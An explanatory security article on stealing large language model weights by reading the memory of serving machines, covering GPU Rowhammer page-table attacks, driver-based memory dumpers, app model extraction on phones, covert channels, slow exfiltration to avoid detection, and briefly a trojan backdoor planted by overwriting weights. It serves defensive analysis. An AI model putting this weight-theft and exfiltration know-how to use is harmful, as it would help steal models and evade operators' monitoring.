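# Stealing an AI model by reading the memory of the machine that runs it: attackers, gains and comparison with query extraction

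## Where a running model's weights lie, and what it means to read them

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chat assistant, consists of an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture describes the model's calculation, including how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and the order of the multiplications. The weights are the numbers used in those multiplications. A developer finds them by training the model, which can cost many millions of dollars. Afterwards, anyone who has the weights can load them onto a suitable machine and run the model, so companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights secret.

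A thief can steal a model's weights from the file in which the developer stores them or from the memory of a machine that is running the model. The machine must load the weights into memory to answer a request, so whoever can read that memory may be able to copy them. *Preventing Neural Network Model Exfiltration in Machine Learning Hardware Accelerators* (Isakov, Bu and colleagues, 2018) listed memory probing among the ways to take a model from the hardware that runs it, though it focused on devices in the field or in customers' hands. The largest models now have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic, an AI developer. Their owners often run them in somebody else's datacentre, where they control the software but not the hardware.

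### From disk to GPU memory

The machine that runs the model, called the host, can hold weights in files on disk, in host memory (the working memory of the main processor, or CPU), and in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs). The GPUs do nearly all of the arithmetic, and their memory is either GDDR chips on the card or stacks of HBM inside the GPU package. A bus called PCI Express (PCIe) connects the GPU to the rest of the host.

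How much there is to steal follows from a multiplication. For a model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each:

$$70 \times 10^{9} \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 140 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes} = 140\ \text{GB}$$

Some operators round the weights to half a byte each to save memory, which would shrink the same model to 35 GB. A model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each would take up 2,000 GB.

In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) timed the startup of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. vLLM first reads a configuration file and builds the empty layers, which took about a tenth of a second whatever the model. It then moves the weights from their files into GPU memory, and the time this took grew in proportion to the model's size, to nearly five seconds for a model with 16 billion weights. With vLLM's default file format, the weights pass through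 host memory on the way. Linux also keeps the contents of recently read files in spare host memory, and Kabakibo and colleagues ran most of their tests with the files already cached there. A host can therefore hold two complete copies of a model, one in GPU memory and one in host memory, until Linux reuses the space. This depends on the loader, however. Tensorizer, from the cloud company CoreWeave, puts the weights straight into GPU memory.

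The weights are on the bus only briefly. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) used a PCIe link that can carry 32 GB per second in each direction and measured peak traffic of 6 GB per second while the weights loaded. At those speeds, 140 GB would take roughly four to 23 seconds to cross a single link. Newer machines have faster connections between CPU and GPU. *FlashBoot* (2026) measured about 185 GB per second on one of them, enough to move a single GPU's 217 GB of weights in 1.2 seconds. The standard loader took 45 to 67 seconds, even with the weights already in host memory, because it moved them in many small pieces.

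A 140 GB model does not fit on one of the 46 GB cards that Jain and colleagues used. It would need at least four, each holding only part of the model. Similarly, in *DeepServe* (2025), a system for serving models at scale, each cooperating process loads only the portion it needs. An attacker who reads one card of four therefore gets about a quarter of the model, which is useless without the other three quarters.

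Once in GPU memory, the weights stay there. The GPU reads them on every pass through the network, roughly once for each word or piece of a word the model produces, but Jain and colleagues stress that it never modifies them. A thief can therefore copy a deployed model over a longer period, because a part read today still fits a part read next week unless the operator replaces the model in between. During training, the weights change at every step, so parts copied at different times would not fit together.

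Someone listening on the PCIe bus, rather than reading memory, would normally get one chance to capture the weights each time the service starts, but there are exceptions. *Layer-wise CPU-GPU Scheduling for LLM Inference on Memory-Limited Consumer GPUs* (2026) deals with models too large for the GPU. It keeps some layers in host memory and sends them to a temporary buffer on the GPU whenever they are needed, so those weights cross PCIe repeatedly and the listener gets repeated chances while the model runs. When DeepServe needs another copy of a running model, it can fetch the weights over a direct link from an accelerator that already has them, so the listener may get no chance to capture them.

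### What keeps others out of that memory

An ordinary program on the same machine cannot directly read the model's weights. The operating system runs each program as a process, which uses virtual addresses that the processor translates into physical ones using a page table. The Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables* explains that each process has its own table. If a process tries to use an address outside its own space, the kernel, the core of the operating system, sends it a signal that usually ends it. GPUs also have page tables for their own memory.

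This protection fails if an attacker can alter the table. Someone who can change an entry can make it point to another program's data and then read that data with ordinary instructions. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that does this on GPUs using Rowhammer, in which rapid, repeated access to one row of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows. The usual remedy is an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits in memory so that some errors can be detected and repaired. On GPUs with GDDR memory, ECC reduces speed by up to 10% and capacity by 6%, and *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers rented out such GPUs with ECC off by default.

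Turning on ECC helps less than it used to. According to a security notice from the research-computing consortium OSG (2026), ECC stopped the earlier GPU attacks, but *GPUThor* (2026) defeats it by flipping several bits. ECC also doesn't hide the contents of memory. It matters to weight theft only because a flipped bit in a page table can let an attacker read memory.

The kernel maintains the page tables, so they do not restrict someone with root control, meaning administrator power over the kernel. In a cloud, the customer usually rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a program called the hypervisor runs several of these on one physical machine. A customer with root control inside the virtual machine still has no protection from someone who controls the hypervisor. Reshetova and Bilbao write in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*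 that the host has traditionally had unlimited access to the data of its guests, the virtual machines it runs. Root control over the hypervisor is therefore a stronger position than root control inside a virtual machine.

Confidential computing is meant to remove that access. The hardware isolates a workload from the machine's operator, usually by encrypting memory. It also issues an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running in the protected environment. The model's owner can withhold the decryption key until they have verified that statement.

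Devices can also read host memory. Direct memory access (DMA) lets a network card or a GPU read and write it without the CPU handling each byte, which is also how the weights cross PCIe so quickly. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* treats DMA as the greatest risk to the integrity of the whole system. A unit called the IOMMU limits the addresses that each device can reach, roughly as page tables do for processes. According to the same document, the IOMMU cannot always distinguish neighbouring devices, and some bridges pass traffic from one device to another without sending it through the IOMMU. None of these mechanisms, including page tables, stops a person who has opened the case and attached a probe to the bus.

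### What counts as a memory read

A memory read means obtaining the contents of the host's memory, or of the buses that carry them, without the model owner's permission. That takes in cases as far apart as a program that picks up a few stray kilobytes and an administrator who saves all of GPU memory to a file. What a given read is worth depends on five properties:

1. Which memory it reaches. A cached file in host memory is complete and in a documented format. One card's GPU memory may hold only part of the model, mixed with working data from users' conversations.
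2. Whether the contents are plain or encrypted. The answer can differ along the path: Jain and colleagues point out that Nvidia's confidential-computing GPUs encrypt transfers over PCIe but hold the weights in HBM as plain numbers, behind rules about who may read them.
3. How much it yields. A memory dump, a copy of a whole region taken at one time, can be very fast. Jain and colleagues put the time to extract 48 GB over PCIe at about 45 seconds, and at that rate 140 GB would take a little over two minutes. A leak of one kilobyte per second would need more than four years.
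4. Whether it happens once or continuously. A single dump catches whatever is there at that moment. An attacker who can keep watching can also fill gaps, correct errors and see what changes.
5. Whether the attacker also has the software's record of what lies where. Root control on the serving machine can provide it. Someone who taps the hardware gets bytes without labels, and has to work out where one block of weights ends and the next begins.

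Jain and colleagues argue that the missing labels hardly matter in an ordinary deployment, because the common frameworks place the weights in large unbroken blocks and in a predictable order, so an attacker can infer the layout from the bytes themselves. Their defence therefore shuffles the layout. They intend one shuffle at start-up to be enough against a single memory dump, and call for reshuffling while the model runs if the attacker can observe memory continuously.

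Three other kinds of theft can end with the attacker in possession of something similar, and people often discuss them together with memory reads.

Copying the weight file gives an attacker the same numbers as reading them from memory, complete and labelled. But the owner can encrypt the stored file, which makes a stolen copy useless without the key. The owner has to do this deliberately, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup can undo all the protection of the running model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* sketches a design in which the weights stay encrypted in storage and only a small trusted program decrypts them and passes them to the accelerator. The better an owner protects the stored weights, the more reason an attacker has to target the running machine instead.

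With a side channel, the attacker measures some physical or timing effect and infers the secret from it. *Kraken* (2026) infers weights from the electromagnetic signals that a processor gives off while it computes. This takes measurements and statistical analysis, and the paper notes that extraction is hard when a model has billions or trillions of weights. It also describes a case where the attacker needs far fewer. Many companies adapt a public model with a method called LoRA, which changes only a small set of weights, so the attacker needs to steal only that set. A memory read takes almost no effort per weight and gives exact values unless the capture introduces errors.

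Query extraction needs no access to the host. The attacker sends the model chosen inputs and learns its parameters or behaviour from the answers. The best-known form is distillation, which trains a second model on those answers so that it behaves similarly. According to *MirageNet* (2026), an attacker can steal an unprotected model directly from a device, but if the model is protected, the attacker has to collect inputs and outputs and train a replica.

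### Three borderline cases

If a program ends without clearing its GPU memory and the system gives that memory to another program, the second program can read the leftover data. The page tables have worked correctly, because the second program is allowed to access that memory. This still counts as a memory read, because the attacker obtains the contents without their owner's permission, even though the first program is no longer running. Unlike with other memory reads, the attacker has little control over how much data they get, because they can read only what has not been overwritten.

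If an attacker sees which addresses the machine uses, when it uses them, and how much traffic passes, but none of the bytes, the attack uses a side channel rather than a memory read. Jain and colleagues say that timing attacks on shared connections reveal only coarse properties of a model, such as its size or architecture. These properties can still help someone who got the bytes elsewhere to interpret them. A single tap on a PCIe bus can provide both side-channel evidence, from the sizes and times of the packets, and a memory read, from their contents.

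Ciphertext without the key is the hardest of the three cases to classify. It is cleaner to count it as a memory read that has so far yielded no weights, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that properly encrypted weights are opaque to anyone who lacks the key. Otherwise, an attacker who copied encrypted memory today and obtained the key next month would count as having read the memory only once the key was obtained. The copy also stays useful while the attacker looks for a key, because the weights of a deployed model do not change. Anything the attacker infers from changes in the ciphertext, without decrypting it, belongs with the side channels.

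### Does this attacker need a defence of their own?

The case for treating the memory reader as a separate threat, and not as one more burglar or one more customer with too many questions, rests on four premises:

1. The weights must be present in usable form wherever the machine computes with them.
2. Some attacker can read them there.
3. That attacker can turn the bytes into a running model and carry them away.
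4. The copy is worth more than what the attacker could get otherwise.

If all four hold, encrypting files and limiting queries will not be enough, and the owner also needs to defend the memory of the running machine.

The safest of these assumptions is that usable weights are present, because matrix multiplication needs the actual values. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on numbers without decrypting them, but in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. However, the presence of the plain numbers somewhere in the machine does not imply that anybody outside the chip can get at them.

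The threat depends largely on who can read the weights, so "some attacker" is too vague. On an unprotected host, a person with root control can read the model's memory almost by definition. It is harder to say whether anyone can read it whom the owner did not already have to trust. Jain and colleagues assume that the serving host has not been compromised and worry about outsiders: other hosts in the datacentre, other GPUs on the same internal network, and people with physical access to the hardware. Anthropic writes that the features for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator are not yet well established, and that in the meantime it relies on its compute providers to keep the building and the hypervisor secure. This arrangement can be reasonable, but it puts the provider's staff, and anyone who has compromised the provider, in a position to attack.

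An attacker who wants to rebuild the model elsewhere has to make sense of the bytes and also get them out, which are largely separate tasks. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) addresses the second. It assumes that a memory read has in effect succeeded and the attacker already has unencrypted weights on the server. The attacker is not a physical insider who could walk out with a USB drive, so the weights have to leave over the network, slowly enough to escape notice. At one megabyte per second, if the attacker risked that rate, 140 GB would take about 39 hours to transfer. Customer records are much smaller, so an operator has a better chance of catching this theft than an ordinary data breach. Anthropic mentions limiting outgoing traffic from servers with decrypted weights as one possible further safeguard, but this would not stop someone who captures the data with a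 device on the bus and carries the device away.

Reading a model's weights from memory is worth the trouble only to the extent that the stolen copy is better than what the attacker could get in other ways. A competitor could instead distil a replica from the model's answers, or download another model whose weights are public. This comparison gets too little attention. Jain and colleagues justify their defence by the value of the weights, because a competitor who has them can reuse, adapt or sell the model at almost no extra cost, but that compares the stolen copy only with having no model.

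Even if all four premises are true, the words "of their own" may be too strong in some cases. An administrator who can dump the serving machine's memory can often also reach the weight file or its decryption key, so if only the memory were protected, that person would simply take the weights from the file. The argument applies much better to people who can reach only the memory, such as another customer on the same GPU or a technician with a probe.

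## Attackers who control the host's software

An administrator can read the memory of every program on their machine, because debuggers and crash reports depend on it. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) used the ordinary Linux interface for this to find a network's weights inside a running program and overwrite a few of them, making the network misbehave on inputs that carried a secret trigger. They wanted to sabotage the model rather than steal it, but the same access also lets an attacker read the weights. Their attack assumed that the attacker already knew the weights and could search memory for the first few bytes.

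An attacker who controls the host's software may be a member of the cloud provider's staff, one of the developer's own administrators, an intruder who has gained administrator rights, or the owner of a phone or appliance that contains the model. All of them can read host memory on an unprotected machine, but they differ in how easily they can access GPU memory and in what else might stop them.

### Reading GPU memory through the driver

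The interface that Costales and colleagues used covers a program's host memory, but a large model's weights mostly sit in GPU memory, which the host reaches through a driver. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) read GPU memory in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*. They were studying how Nvidia GPUs translate addresses and needed to find the GPU's page tables, which have little public documentation, so they added a function to Nvidia's official driver. The function takes any range of physical addresses on the GPU and uses the card's copy engines to send the contents to host memory by DMA. The contents are then saved to a file. Because the function works with physical addresses, the page tables that keep GPU programs apart do not block it. It also did not have to be rewritten for each generation of GPU, since the driver already hides those differences.

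They describe this dumper in a short appendix, as a laboratory tool. The modified driver runs on the machine that holds the GPU, a program on the same machine gives it the command, and the file is saved there too. Installing a driver also requires root control. Jain and colleagues, whose CloakLM defence shuffles the weights in memory, present the dumper as a way for a "non-participating host" to extract GPU memory without running any code on the victim's machine, but the appendix does not support that reading.

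Elsewhere in their paper, Jain and colleagues attribute the same attack to someone with physical access to the accelerator. They consider it compatible with a trusted host because the user-facing software stays unmodified, but their list of trusted components includes the GPU drivers.

Part of the confusion may come from the main result of Zhang and colleagues' paper, a covert channel that does cross between customers. In a covert channel, one program signals to another by competing with it for shared hardware. This one carried up to 31 kilobits per second between two supposedly isolated slices of a GPU. It needs a cooperating program on the victim's side, and sending 140 GB at that rate would take more than a year.

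The dumper is therefore good evidence that an attacker with root control of the GPU's own host can read a model's weights, but it does little to show that a neighbouring machine could. Jain and colleagues made their test dumps with the same technique, so their experiments test what an attacker can do with the bytes, but not whether an outsider could get them.

The dumper also weakens CloakLM, the defence from Jain and colleagues. CloakLM scatters a model's pages around physical memory, and Jain and colleagues concede that an attacker who can read the mapping from virtual to physical addresses can defeat it. Zhang and colleagues found that mapping in their dumps, because the GPU keeps its page tables in its own memory. At least on the two generations of GPU they studied, someone with a full dump could put the pages back in order, though the layers would still be shuffled, which CloakLM does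 separately.

### Root control in the datacentre

The cloud provider's staff can control the hypervisor and use it to read a customer's host memory, including any cached copy of the weight file and any decryption key. GPU memory is harder for them to read. If the provider has assigned a whole GPU to the customer's virtual machine, the driver runs inside that machine, so the staff would have to tamper with the customer's software from the hypervisor or find another route to the card. Unless the customer uses confidential computing, the other obstacles are mostly the provider's own rules and logging. Jain and colleagues' defence does not cover this attacker because it relies on a trustworthy hypervisor, and the provider normally controls the hypervisor that runs a rented virtual machine.

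The developer's own administrators have an easier job. They have root control where the GPU driver runs, so they could install a dumper like the one above or, more simply, change the serving program so that it saves its weights. Encrypting the virtual machine's memory against the provider doesn't stop them, because they work inside the machine. Their employer has to hinder them instead, by giving few people root control on serving machines, requiring a second person to approve software changes, and limiting outgoing traffic. Withholding the decryption key until attestation succeeds can also help if those administrators cannot approve their own changes to the software.

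An intruder has the same access as the account they have taken over, but must avoid being noticed. Replacing a GPU driver normally means stopping every program that uses the GPU, so the intruder would have to cause a restart or wait for one. Linux can also refuse to load drivers that lack a trusted signature. However, a deployed model's weights do not change, so the intruder loses little by waiting. Costales and colleagues note that attackers often go undetected in a system for months.

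Jain and colleagues illustrate the danger from neighbouring machines with the XZ Utils backdoor, malicious code planted in a widely used Linux package and discovered in 2024. The example better fits an attacker who controls the host's software, because such a backdoor compromises the host itself, which Jain and colleagues otherwise assume to be secure.

### Models on phones

The owner of a phone may be able to gain root control by jailbreaking it (removing the manufacturer's restrictions). *TZ-LLM* (2025) gives this as a reason to protect language models on phones from the phones' users. The owner can try as often as they like with no security team watching, and the developer's only defences are those shipped with the app or the phone.

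In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured how well those defences worked. They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and found 1,468 that contained models. In 602 of these (41%), the developers had not encrypted the models, so anyone could get them by unpacking the app. Protection was least common on Google Play, where only 26% of the apps with models protected them.

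For the encrypted models, Sun and colleagues ran apps on their own phone and looked for the decrypted model in memory. They selected 82 apps but could get the machine-learning feature to run in only 29, partly because some apps required a local phone number or bank account. They extracted models from 18 of the 29 (62%, although the paper prints 66%). Developers often license the same model, so those 18 extractions affected 347 apps.

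One app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive as well. Sun and colleagues still recovered the models, because the app had to decrypt both layers before using them. In 12 of the 15 cases they describe in detail, the decrypted model was still in memory when the app was about to free that memory.

The researchers deliberately used simple tools, so a more skilled attacker would probably have done better. However, the largest model in those 15 cases was about 20 MB, and a 140 GB language model is 7,000 times that size. The study is strong evidence that encrypting a model's file does not protect the model in memory, but much weaker evidence about how hard it is to steal a very large model.

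Later work partly confirms these results. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) surveyed model theft from devices in *SoK*. They listed 25 published attacks and reproduced eight, including the one by Sun and colleagues. No code was available for most of the others.

In a small pilot, *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried Sun and colleagues' method on several apps with encrypted models, and it failed on nearly half of the models. Sometimes the expected part of memory was empty because the decryption routine was unfamiliar. In other cases the extracted model lacked information about its inputs and outputs, which makes it hard to use, but the weights may still have been exposed. *THEMIS* also reports an 81% success rate on 403 apps from Google Play, but that is for adding watermarks to models, not for stealing them.

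In another survey, *SoK*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also consider model theft from phones far from trivial, because developers use their own encryption and model formats. They add that observing a running model is practical on the attacker's own phone but requires much stronger assumptions on someone else's.

*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), the newest measurement, covers Apple's own models rather than those in third-party apps. It examined 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's operating systems and found readable weights in 368 of them (32%). The total includes copies of the same model on different platforms, and some weight files passed the test only because the sampled values were all identical. Much of the collection came from system images that Apple distributes publicly, so a thief could get those models without root control of a phone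 or access to its memory.

They also distinguish two levels of control over an Apple device. An attacker with root control can read every model file, which is enough for theft, but needs a deeper jailbreak to change the protected system files.

TrustZone, a protected mode of Arm processors, is a stronger barrier because the phone's main operating system cannot read its memory, even for a user with root control. *TZ-LLM* uses it to protect language models. Speed is a problem because code inside TrustZone cannot easily use the GPU, as 54% of the apps with models in Sun and colleagues' sample did. Some designs therefore protect only part of the model and disguise the weights left outside. Huang and colleagues describe an attack, ArrowMatch, that recovers these weights by comparing them with those of a public model.

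### Data left behind by a finished program

Root control can also expose a model after it has stopped running. Madabhushi, Kundu and Holcomb (2024) demonstrated this in *Memory Scraping Attack on Xilinx FPGAs*. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, and some cloud providers rent them out as accelerators. The researchers ran an image-recognition model in one terminal and waited in another for it to finish. They then used the manufacturer's debugging tools to read the memory the model had occupied, which the board's software had not cleared.

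They recovered the model's name and the image it had been processing. To find the image, they had to run the same publicly available model beforehand and learn where it stores its input. They list weights among what the attack can reveal, but their results do not show any recovered weights.

Madabhushi and colleagues present the attack as one user reading another's data. However, the attacker's terminal shows the prompt that Linux conventionally gives to root, so the attacker may have had root access from the start. If so, the experiment provides less evidence about separation between users than the paper suggests. It still shows that stopping a model does not necessarily clear its data from memory.

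### Why not just copy the file?

An attacker with root control can steal a model more easily by copying an unprotected weight file than by reading memory. Costales and colleagues say that extracting weights from an ordinary file is trivial. Copying the file is easier for the 602 unprotected Android apps, many of Apple's system models, and any server that keeps an unencrypted weight file on a disk its administrators can read.

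The objection fails when there is no readable model file. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes two such cases. The developer may store the model only in encrypted form, or the program may download it straight into memory each time it runs. In both cases, an attacker with privileged access can capture the model as it loads. The researchers got SafetyCore's own model by analysing the stored files, so they didn't need to capture it from memory. A datacentre server might similarly receive its weights over the network or from another accelerator without writing them to its own disk.

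Encryption does not always force the attacker to read the weights from memory, though. If the host decrypts the file in ordinary memory, someone with root control at that moment can take the key and copy the encrypted file later. They still have to read the key from memory, but it is often only 32 bytes long.

A program can erase the key as soon as it has loaded the model, perhaps within minutes of starting, but the weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the service runs. An intruder who arrives after the key is erased, and who cannot restart the service or obtain the key elsewhere, has to take the weights from memory.

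## Attackers who share the machine

A co-tenant is another customer or process on the same physical machine or GPU. Co-tenants can run their own programs but have no administrator privileges, and the page tables should stop those programs from reaching anyone else's data. Cloud providers rely on this isolation when they put several customers on one machine, so a reliable way around it would let an attacker steal another customer's model for the price of renting part of a GPU.

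Published attacks vary widely in how much they read. In some, another user of the machine recovers only fragments of data that a finished program left in memory. In the most extensive, a program with no special privileges copied language models of about 16 GB from GPU memory in a minute and a half each, though only on one type of workstation card and with error correction (ECC) switched off.

### How customers share a GPU

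With time slicing, programs take short turns using the whole GPU processor. Their data stay in GPU memory between turns. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) instead runs several programs at once, each on part of the processor. In both cases, the programs' data can be in the same memory chips, separated only by page tables. Providers often combine these modes with containers, which are packaged programs that share one operating system kernel.

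Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is a stricter arrangement that Nvidia offers on some server cards. It divides the processor and memory into fixed hardware partitions, and each customer gets one. A virtual GPU is a simulated card that the hypervisor presents to a virtual machine. It looks like a whole GPU to the customer, who may have a time-sliced share of one or a MIG partition.

Two customers can also share a host machine without sharing a GPU or its memory. A server often holds eight GPUs, and a provider may rent them out separately.

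### Leftover data

In the oldest results, a program receives memory that another program has released and reads the data left in it. In *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016), Zhou, Diao and colleagues needed no special privileges to recover images and other raw data that ordinary applications, including Chrome and Adobe Reader, had left in GPU memory.

A weight thief would have trouble with this method because a model server keeps its weights in memory until it stops. The software may also wipe memory when a program releases it. *GPUBreach* reports that freed regions were filled with zeros on an RTX A6000 workstation card with a recent Nvidia driver.

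The attack in *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) worked against a running language model. It read local memory, a small, fast scratch area inside the GPU that some manufacturers' cards did not clear between programs. On one AMD card, each query to a model with 7 billion weights leaked about 181 MB, enough to reconstruct the model's response to another user.

The leaked data consisted mostly of temporary values from the calculation, and the same small area leaked repeatedly, so its total size doesn't show how much of the 14 GB model leaked. Turning the leaked values back into text also required the model's weights, which the researchers had because the model was public. So this attack exposes users' conversations, but it assumes that the attacker already has the weights a model thief would want.

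### A covert channel between partitions

MIG's partitions do not share memory, but they do share some of the hardware that translates addresses. Zhang and colleagues built their covert channel on that shared hardware. The time needed to send a 140 GB model through it works out at:

$$\frac{140 \times 10^{9} \times 8\ \text{bits}}{31{,}000\ \text{bits per second}} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 418\ \text{days}$$

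A faster channel would not help much, because the channel needs a cooperating program, and an attacker who has planted one could usually send the weights over the network instead. The channel is attractive only if the operator blocks or watches outgoing traffic. It would suit small secrets much better, because a 32-byte decryption key would cross in less than a hundredth of a second.

### Inferring some of the bits

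*DeepSteal* (2021), by Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, came closer to stealing a model. It used Rowhammer to learn the contents of a neighbouring program's memory rather than damage it. Whether a bit flips under hammering depends partly on the values stored in the rows next to it, so an attacker can place their own data beside the victim's, hammer, and infer the victim's bits from which of their own change. By the definitions used here, this is a side channel, since the attacker never reads the victim's memory.

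The method is slow and yields only part of the model, so the researchers concentrated on the most significant bit of each weight, which narrows down its value the most. They then trained a substitute model, fixing the weights they had recovered in full. If they knew only a weight's leading bits, they trained it within the range those bits allowed. They tested four image-recognition architectures (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, a wide ResNet and VGG-11) on small-image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten kinds of object, the substitutes for the residual networks reached more than 90% accuracy.

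This is good evidence that a thief can do a lot with an incomplete set of bits, but weak evidence about large language models. The smallest of those residual networks has about 11 million weights, so a model with 70 billion has over 6,000 times as many. The attacker would need enough data and computing power to train whatever was missing. The attack also targeted host memory, with the network running on the CPU, rather than GPU memory.

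### From one flipped bit to all of GPU memory

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card. The card was an RTX A6000, which has 48 GB of GDDR6 memory and which cloud companies also rent out. With ECC off, hammering four banks (independently operating sections of a memory chip) produced eight flips. The paper used the flips to sabotage five image-recognition models. A single flip in the exponent of one weight could make that weight enormous, which cut the models' accuracy by between 56% and 80%.

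Eight bit flips in places the attacker can't choose don't help to copy a model if they hit only weights, but they are far more dangerous if one hits a page table. An Nvidia GPU keeps its page tables in the same memory chips as all users' data, and in 2026 three research groups separately showed how to exploit this.

*GPUBreach*, from the same University of Toronto laboratory as the 2025 work, explains the principle most fully. The attacker runs an ordinary GPU program, which has its own page table. A bit flip changes the physical address in one of that table's entries, so one of the program's virtual addresses leads to the wrong page. This is usually useless, but if the wrong page happens to hold another part of the attacker's own page table, the program can edit the table directly. It can then read any address on the card without further flips.

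Most of the difficulty is in getting the driver to put page tables in the right places. The researchers did this with unified virtual memory, which moves data automatically between the CPU and the GPU. The attack works under time slicing and MPS, but not where unified virtual memory is unavailable, such as when several virtual GPUs take turns on one card. It is unknown whether the attack works under MIG or with confidential computing.

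The researchers found 34 flips in the six banks they hammered, and nine of those flips were in suitable positions. Finding each usable flip took about three hours on average. After that, taking control of the card's memory took less than 20 seconds.

### What the attackers read

The best-known figure from this work, a scan of about 47 GB in under five minutes, comes from an experiment on encryption keys. The researchers wanted the private key of another program that was using an Nvidia cryptography library on the same GPU. They first filled the card's free memory with a known pattern, then scanned all of it to see which parts the other program had used, which left about 100 pages to watch. Each key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, and the attack captured it in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

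Weights are an easier target in this respect, because the thief does not have to catch them at the right moment.

The same researchers report in an appendix that they copied 11 public language models from the memory of a running server. The models came from four families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma), and each took up about 16 GB. A complete dump of one model took around 1.5 minutes, or roughly 180 MB per second. At that speed, dumping a 48 GB card would take four and a half minutes, which is consistent with the earlier scan.

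They then computed a few statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, and compared them with those of the four original models. The comparison correctly identified the family of every model, including the fine-tuned versions, in about 15 minutes. The narrowest margin was for the Mistral models, which scored 1.00 out of 1 for similarity to the original Mistral and 0.94 for similarity to Llama 2.

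The researchers describe this as leaking the weights. That seems fair, because the bytes left the victim's memory and the statistics could hardly have matched so well if the dumps had been badly corrupted. But they did not load a dump and run it, and a small proportion of wrong or missing weights would barely have changed an average over a whole layer. They leave recovering a working model to future research. They also knew how the serving software laid out each model in memory, because they had run the public versions beforehand.

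Other groups reached the same kind of access independently, so the result is unlikely to depend on some peculiarity of one laboratory's machine. Hu, Brown and colleagues also altered page tables in *GDDRHammer*, as did Wan, Guo and colleagues in *GeForge*. According to Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, *GeForge* corrupted the page directory, which is one level further up in the structure that translates addresses.

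### From the GPU to the host

All three attacks can also spread from the GPU to the host. A GPU page table can point to host memory as well as GPU memory, so an attacker who controls the table can make the GPU read or write the host's memory by DMA, unless the IOMMU blocks it.

The attacks by Hu and colleagues and by Wan and colleagues required the IOMMU to be off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that this is the default in BIOS settings, which a machine applies before its operating system starts. With the IOMMU off, a compromised card can read and write all of the CPU's memory, and the attacker can gain root control.

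*GPUBreach* obtained a root shell, a command line with full administrator rights, even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the card access some host memory, because the card and its driver exchange messages there. The researchers found dozens of places where the driver used values from this area without checking them, since it was written on the assumption that only trusted parts of the GPU could write there. They planted false values that made the driver overwrite other kernel memory. The exploit left the GPU unusable until a reset, but the rest of the machine kept running.

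The IOMMU gives model weights limited protection from a co-tenant who controls the GPU's page tables, because it protects host memory and the co-tenant can already read the weights in GPU memory. Root access to the host matters more when the attacker and the model are on different cards in the same host, or when the model is spread over several cards. A co-tenant with root access controls the host's software and can, for example, copy an unencrypted weight file.

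How far root control reaches depends on what the customer has rented. If customers run containers on one shared operating system, root on that system exposes all of them. If a customer has a virtual machine and a whole GPU, the published exploit would give them root only inside that virtual machine, where they usually have it already. They would still have to get past the hypervisor to reach other customers.

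### Does error correction stop it?

Until August 2026, switching on ECC was a simple defense against these attacks. ECC repairs any single flipped bit within a small block of memory, and the early attacks produced so few flips that two almost never landed in the same block. Nvidia recommended it for this reason.

*GPUThor*, again from Toronto, produced far more flips. Memory chips have a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours before any bits flip. Earlier attacks evaded it by accessing many decoy rows as often as the rows that cause flips, so most accesses went to decoys. *GPUThor* accesses the rows that cause flips much more often than the decoys. The table compares the published results on the RTX A6000. The researchers counted all of these flips with ECC off.

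| Attack | Flips per GB | ECC during the exploit | Root control of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 16 | Off | No |
| Wan and colleagues | 18 | Off | Only with the IOMMU off |
| *GPUBreach* | 45 | Off | Even with the IOMMU on |
| Hu and colleagues | 758 | Off | Only with the IOMMU off |
| *GPUThor* | 114,488 | On | Even with the IOMMU on |

With ECC off, the increase in bit flips mainly makes the attack faster. Taking over an A6000's memory from scratch took nearly 22 hours with the 2025 hammering method and about one minute with the new one. The increase also makes the attack possible with ECC on, because several flips now sometimes fall in one block.

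If two bits flip in a block, the GPU's error-correcting code (ECC) detects the error but cannot repair it, and the driver shuts down every program on the GPU. The shutdown takes about 10 milliseconds, during which the attacker's program can still use the corrupted page table. Three flips can register as a single error, in which case ECC "repairs" the wrong bit and the programs keep running.

According to the paper, the researchers obtained a root shell with ECC on only on the RTX A6000. The other three cards tested, the RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000, were rented from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) also mentions root only on the A6000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports a root shell with ECC on for all four cards, possibly because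 the researchers did take over the memory of all four with ECC off.

That detail about the rented cards is worrying in itself. A customer who wanted to follow Nvidia's advice could not have done so.

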